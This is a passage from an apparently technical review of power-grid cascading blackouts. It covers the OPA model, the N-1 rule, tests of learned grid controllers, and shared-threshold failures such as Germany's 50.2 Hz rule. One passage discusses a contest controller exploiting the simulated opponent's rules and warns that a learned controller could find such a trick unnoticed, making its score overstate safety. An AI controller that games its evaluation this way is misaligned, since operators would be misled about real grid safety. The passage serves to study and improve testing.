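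Average line loading also stayed about the same, so the grid did not lose margin as it adapted. Postponing a burst moves it to a time when the lines have room, which relieves the underlying stress, not only its symptom. Larger bursts overwhelmed the control, and blackouts became more frequent despite it, many of them at night and in the early morning, when the appliances were catching up on postponed use. The result also comes from a grid with an unusually light tail. Carreras and colleagues report an exponent of 1.88 without bursts, which would make a blackout ten times larger about 76 times rarer, compared with seven to fourteen times rarer in the North American records.

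*The impact of risk-averse operation on the likelihood of extreme events* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2009) uses a simpler model of infrastructure to simulate two operators who control how quickly they upgrade and replace components. Risk-averse operation reduced the number of failures but made extreme events more likely. This does not contradict the case for a risk-averse objective such as CVaR, which gives extra weight to the largest losses rather than treating all failures with caution. It does mean that a designer should test a risk-averse controller on a grid that can adapt to it.

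### The N-1 rule over the long run

Ren and colleagues used OPA to compare two ways of deciding which lines to strengthen on the 118-node grid. Under the N-1 rule, engineers check the ten most severe single-line failures every day and strengthen any line that would overload. Under the alternative, they wait until a cascade cuts off customers and then strengthen the lines that tripped. Each run simulated 50,000 potential cascades. The results come from the last 30,000, which would cover about 82 years at one per day.

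Average line loading was about 41 percent lower under the N-1 rule, and the grid needed about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt served. If the load had been spread evenly, a 41 percent reduction would have required only 1.7 times the capacity. But flows ranged from 10 to 95 percent of the lines' limits, which suggests that much of the extra capacity was hardly used.

This capacity mainly removed small cascades, and the two policies otherwise produced almost the same distribution of blackout sizes. Under the N-1 rule, 11.4 percent of the simulated cascades still cut off some customers. If cost is proportional to the power lost, the larger cascades carried more than twice the risk of the smaller ones. Checking ten failures instead of one prevented many more small cascades, but checking fifty instead of ten made almost no difference to the distribution.

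The likely explanation is that the N-1 rule covers only one failure at a time. In OPA, several lines can trip on the same day, and an overload can spread after the first trip. The rule requires no margin for these combinations, however many single failures are on the list to be checked.

The experiment compares the N-1 rule with another policy that also strengthens lines, rather than with doing nothing, and real utilities use both. It therefore does not show that a grid could safely drop the rule. The fourfold capacity is also not an estimate of the rule's cost to an operator. The simulated engineers respond to every violation by strengthening a line, whereas a real operator can often run a more expensive plant instead, as in the city that buys 40 MW locally. But the result weakens the idea that a learned controller is safe from large cascades as long as it obeys the N-1 rule. The rule limits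 how far the controller can reduce the margin against single failures, while the largest blackouts usually involve more than one failure.

### What the experiment implies for learned controllers

A learned controller that reroutes power to clear overloads would act much like the measure in the small-overload experiment. Its training would probably include many small disturbances, because these are common and the controller can fix them. It would prevent lines from tripping as long as only a few were overloaded, but it might do little against a large disturbance unlike those in its training. If utilities then had fewer blackouts and spent less on lines, growing demand could reduce the margin even if the controller never made a mistake.

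The simulated protection differs from a real controller because it works perfectly up to 10 overloaded lines and not at all above that. A real controller would sometimes fail on small problems and sometimes limit large ones, for instance by splitting the grid or cutting off a few customers early. If it reduced the chance of a line tripping at every stage of a cascade, the results for stronger lines would be a better guide to its effects.

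Real utilities also invest before a blackout happens, because planning standards require them to fix lines that would overload after a single failure. In OPA's basic version, an overload that operators clear before anyone loses power leads to no upgrade. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that engineers also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, though less intensely than to real blackouts. A learned controller could strengthen this response if it recorded every overload it cleared and planners treated the records as evidence that a line needed more capacity.

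On the other hand, some controllers would use up margin more directly than the simulated measure does. Operators may install a controller specifically to carry more power on the same lines. The margin could then erode in months instead of years, because operators would not need to wait for demand to grow.

The simulated measure could represent a conventional optimizer or better-trained staff just as well as a machine-learning controller, so the experiment supports the claim that optimization can make large failures more common, but not the claim that learned controllers are worse. A change in the frequency of large blackouts takes years or decades to detect, but operators record line loadings all the time. If average loading rises after they install a controller, they are giving up margin, even if there has been no blackout.

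### How far to trust the model

OPA calculates only the steady flow of power after each trip and leaves out much of what happens in a real blackout, including voltage collapse, faulty protection equipment, human error and the time between events. *Nodal Braess's Paradox and Inertia Destabilization with Dynamic Node and Line Failures* (2026) points out that most physics models of cascades also focus on steady states and line failures. They omit the brief swings after a fault, when a change in frequency can disconnect generators and overload more lines. A controller that handles OPA's overloads well could still fail during such a swing.

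Ren and colleagues defend the model's simplicity by analogy with control systems, in which feedback often determines the overall behavior and the details of the controlled equipment matter little. In OPA, the feedback between blackouts and upgrades may likewise matter more than the details of each cascade. The analogy is a good argument for the general mechanism of margin erosion but weaker support for exact figures such as 110 percent or 13 years, which depend on how quickly demand grows, how much engineers strengthen a line and what leads them to do it.

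The OPA model reproduces several statistics of real blackouts. In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues compared it with NERC's data on blackout sizes in the western United States and a ten-year record of 8,864 line outages from one utility there. On networks with 1,553 and 2,504 nodes, OPA closely matched the distributions of blackout sizes and of line outages per blackout. It also matched the rate at which failures led to further failures.

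On the most detailed network, with 19,402 nodes, the match "fails fairly badly". More than half of its lines are on branches with only one path to the main grid, and the usual settings didn't work for them. The researchers divided p₁ by ten for these lines, and the model then fit the data again. They give a physical reason for the change, but they chose its size by fitting the same kind of data they used to judge the result. The final match is therefore weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

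Even a perfect match would show only that OPA reproduces how often blackouts of each size happen under current practice. It would not directly test the mitigation experiments, which predict how those frequencies would change if operators handled small overloads differently. The experiments also used grids of 118 and 382 nodes. The 2019 study of line reliability used 1,600 because, according to Carreras and colleagues, networks with fewer than 400 are too small to show clearly how behavior changes near the critical point. *Analysis and Mitigation of Cascading Failures Using a Stochastic Interaction Graph* (2025) notes that researchers still use OPA and its variants to test ways of limiting cascades, so someone could repeat the small-overload experiment on the western network.

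The assumption of steady growth is also uncertain. OPA adds power plants whenever the margin gets too small, but in North America demand is now outpacing new resources at the fastest rate since NERC began tracking in 1995, according to Power Magazine. Margins could shrink faster than in the model. Dobson and colleagues say that how close real grids are to the long-run balance OPA reaches is an open question. If a grid is far from that balance, the effect of a new controller could be quite different from the simulated one for decades.

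*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) most directly challenges OPA's explanation of heavy tails. It simulates cascades on fixed grids, including a simplified model of the western US network. The simulations vary the tolerance, which is how far the flow on a line can rise above its normal level before the line fails. They also vary whether all overloaded lines fail at once or only the most overloaded one fails before the flows readjust. The one-at-a-time rule is more realistic when lines heat up slowly, because the first failure may relieve the other lines.

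Blackouts were almost always either very small or very large when tolerances were low, but their sizes roughly followed a power law when tolerances were higher. On the western network, the power law appeared when lines could carry a little more than twice their normal flow, or about 1.8 times if they failed one by one. The N-1 rule made cascades much less likely but did not eliminate the very large ones, which agrees with the long-run result from OPA. Large cascades under this rule typically took out about 40 percent of the lines if the lines failed all at once and 6 percent if they failed one by one.

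A controller's effect on large blackouts may therefore depend on details that OPA fixes in advance. A controller that acts quickly enough to relieve one line before the next fails could make the largest blackouts much smaller. But if that speed were used to justify running lines with less tolerance, cascades could again either stop at once or spread across much of the grid.

Kornbluth and colleagues also doubt that self-organized criticality explains the heavy tail. They suggest that utilities compromise between risk and price. If each failure causes b further failures on average, a cascade that starts with one failure averages 1/(1 − b) failures in total when b is below 1. Utilities want to keep b below 1 to avoid the collapse of the whole grid, but each further reduction costs money, so they settle for a value just below 1. The simulations used fixed grids, so they did not test whether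 growth and upgrades could also bring b close to 1. Both explanations imply a similar risk for a utility that cuts costs. The average cascade has 10 failures at b = 0.90, 20 at 0.95, and 100 at 0.99, so the same small loss of margin adds far more failures on a grid that already has little margin.

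## Tests of learned controllers on simulated grids

The OPA experiments use simple rules to represent better control. Other researchers have tested learned software, though mostly over simulated days or weeks instead of decades. This software often performs well on average, but researchers using exact searches have found errors hundreds of times larger than the average. One controller trained without unexpected line outages lost two-thirds of its contest score when they occurred. However, the best controller in a November 2026 study of cascades reduced both the average and largest losses.

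### Neural networks that imitate optimal power flow

A neural network can learn to imitate optimal power flow by training on thousands of demand patterns that a conventional program has already solved. As with other learned controllers, nothing guarantees that its schedules stay within the limits of lines and generators. Engineers usually judge such a network by its average error on demand patterns left out of training.

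*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to calculate a neural network's largest constraint violation over all allowed inputs. Each neuron in the network computes a weighted sum. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs it; otherwise the neuron is off and outputs zero. Once a solver fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and the largest violation for that pattern is easy to find. With 150 neurons there are up to 2^150 on-off patterns, far too many to try one by one. The solver therefore splits the patterns into groups and discards any group that cannot contain a violation larger than the largest found so far. When no groups are left, the largest violation found is the worst case.

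A tiny network shows how exact answers differ from quick ones. Suppose it calculates the flow on a line from a demand d between 60 and 100 MW:

flow = 60 + 2·max(0, d − 70) − 1.5·max(0, d − 80)

A quick method bounds each term separately. The second term is at most 60 and the third may subtract nothing, so the method gives an upper bound of 120 MW. But when d is above 80, both neurons are on and the formula simplifies to 40 + 0.5d, which reaches only 90 MW. At lower values of d, the flow never exceeds 80 MW. If the line's limit is 100 MW, the exact search proves that the network never overloads it, while the quick method cannot rule out a 20 MW overload.

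Venzke and colleagues let each load vary between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum and took 100,000 sample patterns for training and testing. They then compared three measures of how far the networks' schedules exceeded limits:

| Grid and limit | Average on test samples | Largest in all samples | Worst over all allowed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes, generators | 0.24 MW | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW |
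| 118 nodes, generators | 8.2 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW |
| 118 nodes, lines | 1.35 MW | 15.6 MW | 511 MW |
| 300 nodes, generators | 15.3 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW |
| 300 nodes, lines | 96 MW | 693 MW | 3,449 MW |

The worst line overload on the 118-node grid was 33 times the largest in the samples and almost 380 times the average. The search also proved that no allowed input could overload any line on the 57-node grid.

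The worst case may also be extremely unlikely. It lies at the edge of the allowed range, and because the test lets loads vary independently, it may combine maximum demand in one town with minimum demand in the next, whereas real loads tend to rise and fall together. Verification doesn't account for how likely each load pattern is, so it shows how bad an error can be but not how often it will happen.

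Engineers can also lower the worst-case figures fairly easily by training a network on a wider range of demand than it will meet in use. When Venzke and colleagues took networks trained on the full range and checked them only for loads between 68 and 92 percent, every worst-case figure on three of the grids fell by more than 80 percent. This doesn't help if demand unexpectedly leaves that narrower range, which is when an operator most needs a safe schedule.

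### Training against the worst case

The 2020 method used a simplified, linear model of power flow, and exact search becomes very slow with the full equations. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, instead used a refined version of the quick method. It calculates an upper bound on the worst violation, then tightens it by splitting the problem until time runs out. A coarser form of the calculation is fast enough to use during training, so they could penalize a network for its worst possible violation as well as its errors on the examples.

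The table shows their results on generator limits for networks that predict the voltage at every node. Values are in megawatts, converted from their units at 100 MW each, the usual value for these test grids.

| Grid | Training | Average violation | Largest in 5,000 tests | Upper bound on the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 nodes | Ordinary | 2.2 MW | 121 MW | 7,098 MW |
| 118 nodes | With worst-case penalty | 1.5 MW | 148 MW | 232 MW |
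| 793 nodes | Ordinary | 0.1 MW | 75 MW | 382,000 MW |
| 793 nodes | With worst-case penalty | 0.1 MW | 76 MW | 466 MW |

The figure of 382,000 MW is 29 times the grid's total demand. It mainly reflects a calculation that ran out of time while its bound was still very loose, and no one found a violation of that size. The new training did not reduce the largest violation found in the tests, which rose on the smaller grid. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from networks becoming easier to check rather than safer.

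With ordinary training, the true worst case on the 118-node grid could be anywhere between 121 and 7,098 MW. Adding the penalty narrows that range to between 148 and 232 MW, which is narrow enough for an operator to plan for. The networks' costs stayed within about 2 percentage points of those from ordinary training, and training took at most 42 percent longer.

Generator violations are also easier to fix, because software can cap each generator's output, but nobody can set line flows directly. The penalty eliminated possible line-flow violations on the 57-node grid and cut the bound on them to less than a seventh of its previous value on the other grids. On the 793-node grid, the bound on voltage errors fell from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times, which Giraud and colleagues say may still be too large for widespread use.

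Both studies consider changes in demand on a grid with all its lines in service. A neural network could pass such a check and still produce a dangerous schedule after a line trips. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) addresses this problem with a certificate that has separate bounds for each line outage.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

Running a power grid takes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the options available later. Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE, tests software on such a series. The Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which began in 2019, are based on Grid2Op. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which attracted more than 300 participants.

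Each run covers one week in steps of five minutes. At every step the controller receives the flow on each line, the production and consumption at each node, and how long each disconnected line has been out. It can change the output of power plants, which is expensive, or reroute power by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations, which is cheap. There are more than 70,000 possible switching actions. The controller can simulate an action before choosing it, but it doesn't know what faults are coming.

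A line that stays overloaded for too long trips automatically, which can start a cascade. The run ends as soon as any customer loses power, so the contest measures how long a controller keeps everyone supplied, not how large the blackout would have become. Losing one town counts as the same failure as losing the whole grid at the same moment.

In the 2020 contest, weekly scores ranged from −100, for an immediate blackout, to 100. Doing nothing scored 0 and completing the week scored 80, with up to 20 more points for cutting operating costs. The final score was the average over 24 weeks. The first contest rewarded spare capacity on every line, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). Under the 2020 rules, spare capacity raised the score only if it prevented a failure or lowered costs.

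The score used in training also affects how well a controller protects the grid. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained controllers on a 14-node grid to look several moves ahead, using a method based on the game-playing program AlphaZero. A controller that earned points only for keeping the grid running lasted an average of 98.4 percent of a four-week run. Another, which earned points for efficiency in the form of lower energy losses, reached 83 percent, although its training was slower and did not finish.

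### Unexpected outages and unfamiliar grids

The 2020 contest had a track in which a simulated opponent disconnected lines without warning. It could disconnect one of ten lines once a day, for four hours. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) ran the same controllers in that contest and in an earlier one without an opponent.

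| Controller | Contest it entered | Score without surprise outages | Score with surprise outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | With outages | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Huawei | With outages | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| State Grid of China | With outages | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| A leading earlier entry | Without outages | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Rule that only reconnects lines | None | 25.8 | 10.8 |

State Grid's controller ranked first without outages, partly because it kept energy losses low, but third with them. This is a small example of the suspected trade-off, since the most efficient controller was not the most robust. But Baidu's controller scored almost as well without outages and much better with them, so robustness may require only a small sacrifice in normal performance. The entry from the earlier contest suggests that controllers need to train on outages, although Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only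 one strong entry of that kind.

They also measured how well each controller prepared for faults. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked for overloads before the controller could react. Baidu's controller did best. Huawei's was usually little better than the rule that only reconnects lines, though its contest score was almost five times as high. It may have scored well in the contest by correcting overloads after a fault instead of keeping margin beforehand, which works as long as the correction is possible and arrives in time.

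Controllers have struggled more on larger grids with several outages at once. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tested controllers that could only switch connections. Their own controller uses a neural network to predict which actions will cause overloads. They compared it with one trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. The table shows the average share of a week that each controller kept everyone supplied.

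| Grid | Surprise outages | Ordinary PPO | Dogoulis and Cordy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | None | 83% | 100% |
| 36 nodes | None | 69% | 88% |
| 118 nodes | Up to three lines at a time | 6% | 22% |

The largest grid also had more wind and solar power, so the outages account for only part of the drop. A specialized controller adapted from the winner of a 2023 contest lasted 36 percent of the week on that grid. It cannot run on other grids unless its list of actions is rebuilt, which takes considerable work.

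On the two smaller grids, a search that simulated every available action one step ahead did at least as well as the learned controllers. The search took 184 milliseconds per step on the 36-node grid, compared with about one millisecond for Dogoulis and Cordy's controller. That difference hardly matters when decisions are five minutes apart, but the search might be too slow on a real grid with thousands of nodes.

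The 2026 contest gives further evidence that a controller can perform well without learning. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses conventional optimization and short simulations, with no learned decision rule. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios on a 118-node grid with surprise outages. In 2020, four of the five best entries in each track used reinforcement learning, and they easily beat the organizers' expert system. All of them also used the simulator to check their actions. These contests don't show that learned controllers are generally more or less reliable than conventional ones, and the strongest entries often combine the two approaches.

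There is much less evidence about unfamiliar grids. A second track in 2020 tested controllers on new mixes of generation, but the share of renewable energy stayed within the 10 to 30 percent range they had trained on. The best score was 51. Dogoulis and Cordy split the data for each grid into training and test weeks, so they tested controllers on new weeks but a familiar grid. Neither result shows what a controller would do after a utility builds several new lines.

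### Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

A controller can have a high average and still fail badly in some runs, and those failures would matter much more to a grid operator than the average. Zetto and colleagues' best controller averaged 7,937 steps out of 8,064, with a standard deviation of 515. About the same figures would result if 94 percent of runs finished and 6 percent failed a week early.

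Even a perfect test record leaves room for failures. If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a controller completes all 24 weeks of the 2020 contest, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 12 percent of weeks, or six failures a year. Dogoulis and Cordy's controller completed all five test weeks on the 14-node grid, but with so few runs the exact bound is 45 percent. Showing with the same confidence that a controller fails no more than once a decade requires about 30 simulated years, or 1,560 weekly runs, without a failure.

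Computers can simulate that many weeks, but the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the simulator leaves out faulty protection relays, a thousand simulated years without a failure are no evidence that the controller can handle them. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test problems designed with major grid operators, describes more realistic simulators as necessary before such controllers can be deployed.

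The bound also limits only how often failures happen, not how large they are. A network that produces no line overloads in 5,000 random tests could still produce them for 0.06 percent of inputs, or about five hours a year if it sets a new schedule every five minutes. Some could be far larger than anything in the test, as the exact search on the 118-node grid found.

### Looking for failures on purpose

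Testers can save time by starting from dangerous conditions instead of waiting for them. Suppose two particular lines fail together in one week out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary weeks has a 10 percent chance of including such a week. If testers instead simulate 1,000 weeks with the double fault and the controller fails in 60, they can estimate that this fault causes six failures per million weeks. The estimate depends on knowing how often the double fault occurs. Testers also can't find failures that start with a fault they didn't include.

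The contest opponent is a fairly weak search of this kind. It favors heavily loaded lines, whose loss is more dangerous, but otherwise chooses at random. Omnes and colleagues considered training an opponent to find each controller's weaknesses but did not try it, because it would need a varied set of reliable controllers to train against.

A fixed opponent also has rules that a controller can exploit. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) lists unpredictability among the principles for designing an opponent, so that controllers do not adapt to its particular behavior. In the 2026 contest, the opponent could not start an attack in a region if any of the lines it might attack there was already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues openly used this rule by having their controller keep one such line disconnected in each region when the grid was lightly loaded. This prevented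 some simulated attacks, but on a real grid it would reduce the safety margin without any benefit, since disconnecting a line does not stop a storm.

They chose this tactic themselves and explained it clearly. A learned controller could find a similar trick during training without anyone noticing, and its high score would then overstate its safety. Testing the controller against a second opponent that follows different rules would help reveal such a trick.

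### Controllers trained to stop cascades

The contests end when the first customer loses power, but other researchers train controllers to act after a cascade has begun. These controllers can disconnect a healthy line to shift power away from an overloaded part of the grid, which can stop further trips.

*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, June 2025) presents such a controller. An influence graph records how the failure of one line affects the chance that others fail next. Zhou and colleagues extended this idea so that each stage of a cascade depends on all earlier outages, current flows and the controller's actions. After each stage, the controller may disconnect one line or do nothing. In real cascades, 10 to 20 minutes typically pass between stages, which leaves time for a fast program to respond.

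The researchers started training from a controller that nearly always did nothing, so that it would learn to intervene only where this helped. They then ran 1,000 cascade simulations with random starting conditions on each of two grids, with and without the controller. On the 118-node grid, where two to four lines failed at the start, the controller clearly reduced the number of cascade stages and line outages, but it only slightly reduced the amount of demand cut off.

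The training score explains much of this difference. The controller lost one point for each further stage, about one point for each line outage, and only one point for cutting off all remaining customers in a single stage. A controller trained with more weight on lost demand might protect customers better.

Sami, Biswas and Naeini gave lost demand more weight in *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (November 2026). In their score, losing all demand counts as much as losing every line. On each of three grids, they simulated 500 cascades that began with two random line failures, using 400 for training and 100 for testing. Their best controller, Graph PPO, combines PPO with a neural network that accounts for the grid's layout. The table compares its results with those of the same cascades without control.

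| Grid | Average loss without control | Largest loss without control | Change in average loss | Change in largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes | 3,626 MW | 5,019 MW | −28% | −25% |
| 57 nodes | 512 MW | 750 MW | −25% | −24% |
| 118 nodes | 3,933 MW | 4,247 MW | −5% | −3% |

The average loss and the largest loss both fell on every grid, which is evidence against a simple trade of smaller average losses for larger extreme ones. The largest loss fell slightly less than the average each time, but it comes from one cascade out of 100, so the difference may be due to chance.

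The gains on the 118-node grid were small, perhaps because the test cascades were so severe. Total demand in the standard version of this grid is 4,242 MW, so the average cascade without control cut off nearly all of it. Graph PPO reduced the number of lines out of service, including those it disconnected itself, by 15 percent, but it reduced demand losses by only 5 percent. As in the influence-graph study, counting lines overstates the benefit to customers.

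Three of the six learned controllers that Sami and colleagues tested raised the average loss on the 118-node grid by 4 to 7 percent and the largest loss by 4 to 9 percent, compared with no control. All three had reduced both figures on the smaller grids, so success on a small test grid is weak evidence that the same method will work on a larger one.

The comparison with conventional methods is also limited. Sami and colleagues tested a simple rule that disconnects the line whose loss should matter least. The rule raised the average loss on the 118-node grid by 24 percent, so beating it does not show that a learned controller is better than a good optimizer that can also adjust power plants or cut off a few customers early. Every test also began with a cascade, so the study doesn't show how often the controllers would disconnect lines unnecessarily after harmless faults. Zhou and colleagues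 included outages that would not have spread, and doing nothing was their controller's most frequent action.

Of these tests, only the influence-graph study plots the whole distribution of cascade sizes, including the demand lost. Its 1,000 runs give some information about events as rare as one in a few hundred simulated outages, but not about rarer ones. Sami and colleagues report the smallest, largest and average losses and their spread. The contests report average scores, and the studies of optimal power flow measure limit violations but do not follow any cascade that might result.

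Demand does not grow in any of the tests, and operators cannot use up the margin that a controller creates. The contests replay prepared schedules of demand on a grid whose lines have fixed limits. Zhou and colleagues mention OPA's slow process of growth and upgrades but simulate only the fast process. Their results could therefore be correct, and margins could still erode afterward as they did in the OPA experiments.

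Researchers could test this by adding a learned controller to OPA, since Zhou and colleagues say another cascade model could easily replace theirs. They would simulate the grid for several decades with and without the controller, then compare how often the largest blackouts occur after the grid has adapted. A third set of runs with a conventional optimizer would show whether any increase comes from learning or simply from better control.

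## Many controllers reacting to the same signal

The tests on simulated grids put one controller in charge of a whole network. On a real grid, millions of devices have their own controls, including solar inverters, batteries, heat pumps and the backup systems of data centers. Devices that are safe individually can cause a large failure together if they share a signal, a threshold, a model or a supplier. The best-documented cases come from simple settings that people chose, but learned controllers could fail together in the same way.

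### A thousand devices

Suppose a grid has 1,000 devices of 1 MW each, and on any day each has a 1 percent chance of switching off by mistake. If they fail independently, the average loss is 10 MW and the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 MW

The loss would exceed 30 MW on fewer than one day in ten million, so a 30 MW reserve is ample. If all the devices instead follow one rule, which misfires on 1 percent of days, the average loss is still 10 MW, but on any given day the grid loses either nothing or 1,000 MW. The standard deviation is 99 MW, and the reserve falls short three or four times a year.

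Testing one device at a time would not reveal the difference, because each device fails 1 percent of the time in both cases. If every pair of devices has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total loss grows by a factor of 1 + 999ρ. At ρ = 0.01, a correlation so weak that a test of a few devices would almost certainly miss it, the standard deviation more than triples to 10.4 MW.

When 1,000 small devices follow the same rule, they in effect become one large component. The N-1 rule protects against the loss of that component only if planners know it exists and add it to their list of possible failures.

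### Prices as a shared signal

Under real-time pricing, the price customers pay changes every few minutes with the wholesale market. When wind power drops, the price rises and flexible devices delay drawing power. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) showed that this creates a feedback loop that can become unstable.

In the simplest version of their model, the operator expects demand in the next five minutes to equal demand in the last five, and sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit. If the price is too high, customers use less, so the operator forecasts low demand and sets a low price. Customers then use more, and the price rises again. The size of these swings depends on elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. If θ is the elasticity of demand divided by the elasticity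 of supply, small deviations from the balanced price follow

next deviation ≈ −θ × current deviation

At θ = 0.5, a price 10 percent too high is followed by one 5 percent too low and then one 2.5 percent too high. At θ = 1.2, the same price is followed by one 12 percent too low and then one 14.4 percent too high, and the swings keep growing. Roozbehani and his coauthors proved that prices settle if θ stays below 1 at every price. When random disturbances continue, their upper limit on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), so that limit is five times as high at θ = 0.9 as at θ = 0.5, and 50 times as high at θ = 0.99.

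One more flexible device hardly changes θ, so the danger depends on how many customers respond. When about 30 percent of average demand responded to prices in a simulated day, volatility was 2.3 times as high as without real-time pricing. With more than 90 percent responding, it was 51 times as high, although that simulation also assumed generating costs rose more steeply. Better forecasts helped only a little. When the operator forecast demand from a weighted sum of several past values, simulated prices still failed to settle from every starting point once θ exceeded about 1.05.

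The model leaves out the limits of power lines and power plants. In the model, responsive customers adjust fully within five minutes, and slower customers would make the market more stable. The model also treats customers as one average customer, and real differences among them might seem likely to smooth out the swings.

In *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013) tested this with a million simulated customers who do not communicate. Each customer has a maximum price and buys one unit of power when the market price falls to that level. The maximum then drops at random, because the customer's need has been met. While the customer waits to buy again, the maximum has a 0.1 percent chance of rising at each step.

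When the price was unusually low, many customers bought at once despite having different acceptable prices, and demand peaked at more than 100 times its average. Prices were below half the average only 0.14 percent of the time, but customers made 16 percent of all purchases then. The strategy saved them money, since they paid an average of 0.65 when the average market price was 1. Large peaks also appeared with other price patterns, including one based on a century of stock-market data.

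In this simulation, demand does not affect the price. In a real market, a rush of buyers would raise the price, which would discourage some of them but could also start the swings that Roozbehani and colleagues describe. The simulation also leaves out ordinary, inflexible demand. If flexible use made up 10 percent of average demand and peaked at 100 times its own average, total demand would still reach about 11 times its average.

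Learned controllers could run into this problem even if each one is well trained. Suppose engineers train a home-battery controller on past prices, and it learns to charge when power is cheapest. That works for one battery, but if a million homes install the controller, they all charge at the same time and the price jumps. Widespread adoption has then caused a distribution shift, because the training data included no price jumps of this kind. Engineers could instead train many copies together in a simulator where demand affects the price, but the result would depend on how many other batteries they assumed.

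### Many owners, each protecting one part

Controllers can also produce large failures without a shared signal if each one is designed to benefit only its own owner, regardless of the damage it spreads to others. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* studies this by dividing the forest in the highly optimized tolerance (HOT) forest-fire model among several owners. Each owner tries to maximize the value of the surviving trees on one plot, minus the cost of planting.

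The simplest case is a line of N cells in which a spark is equally likely to land anywhere. Planting a tree costs a fraction c of what a surviving tree is worth. A single owner of the whole line does best by leaving a gap after every k trees, where

k = √(N(1 − c) + 1) − 1

With N = 10,000 and c = 0.5, a single owner would leave a gap after about every 70 trees. If every cell has a different owner, each one plants as long as the tree's chance of survival, 1 − k/N, exceeds c. Unbroken stands of equal length contain between about 2,500 and 5,000 trees, so one spark can burn up to half the line. The forest's net value falls from about 4,860 trees to at most 2,500, and possibly to zero, because each owner considers the risk to their own tree but not the risk it creates for thousands of others.

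The main simulations divided a 128-by-128 grid into equal squares held by between 1 and 16,384 owners. With fewer than 256 owners, the total value stayed fairly close to the single-owner result in many settings. With 4,096 owners and free planting, it fell almost to zero. The fire size that only one fire in ten exceeded grew steadily as the number of owners rose.

Forests with 16 to 1,024 owners also lost much less of their value than a forest with one owner when sparks began to fall in a different part of the grid. Separate owners build firebreaks even where sparks are rare, to keep out their neighbors' fires, and neighbors often end up sharing one. These firebreaks spread protection more evenly but leave less land for trees.

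Forests split among a moderate number of owners therefore had larger fires but depended less on correct assumptions about the hazard. This suggests that splitting control of a grid among several optimizers would not necessarily make it more fragile, but we can't tell from the model how many forest owners correspond to a real power market.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when generators produce more power than customers use, and falls when they produce less. Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, explains that requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006 made German generators on low-voltage lines switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. When solar power was rare, this did little harm and even helped to reduce the surplus.

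Germany then installed a great deal of solar power. Ecofys found that about 9 gigawatts of it could switch off at once on a sunny day, while the connected European grid had enough reserves to cover the loss of only 3, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi). If a surplus of 2 gigawatts pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz, the rule would switch off those 9 gigawatts and leave a shortage of 7.

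FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from a German standards body, notes that new solar systems had followed different rules since April 2011. Existing systems still needed new settings. An ordinance of July 2012 required grid operators to retrofit solar systems above 10 kilowatts to disconnect in steps, according to BDEW's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung in Kraft getreten* (2012), a notice from the utilities' association. By August 2014 the program covered about 200,000 systems, but pv magazine (2014) reported that the work was delayed because it involved network operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers.

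The ministry's page also describes a second shared threshold. Wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. This rule was arguably worse because it would remove generation when the grid was already short of power. In December 2014 the government approved an amendment that required new settings at about 21,000 plants.

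### Virginia's data centers

On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the line's protection worked correctly. About 1,500 MW of data-center demand still left the grid, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

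Data centers switch to backup power when the voltage drops, and many battery systems switch back within moments. But some data centers also count the dips, and typically, after three within a minute, they stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

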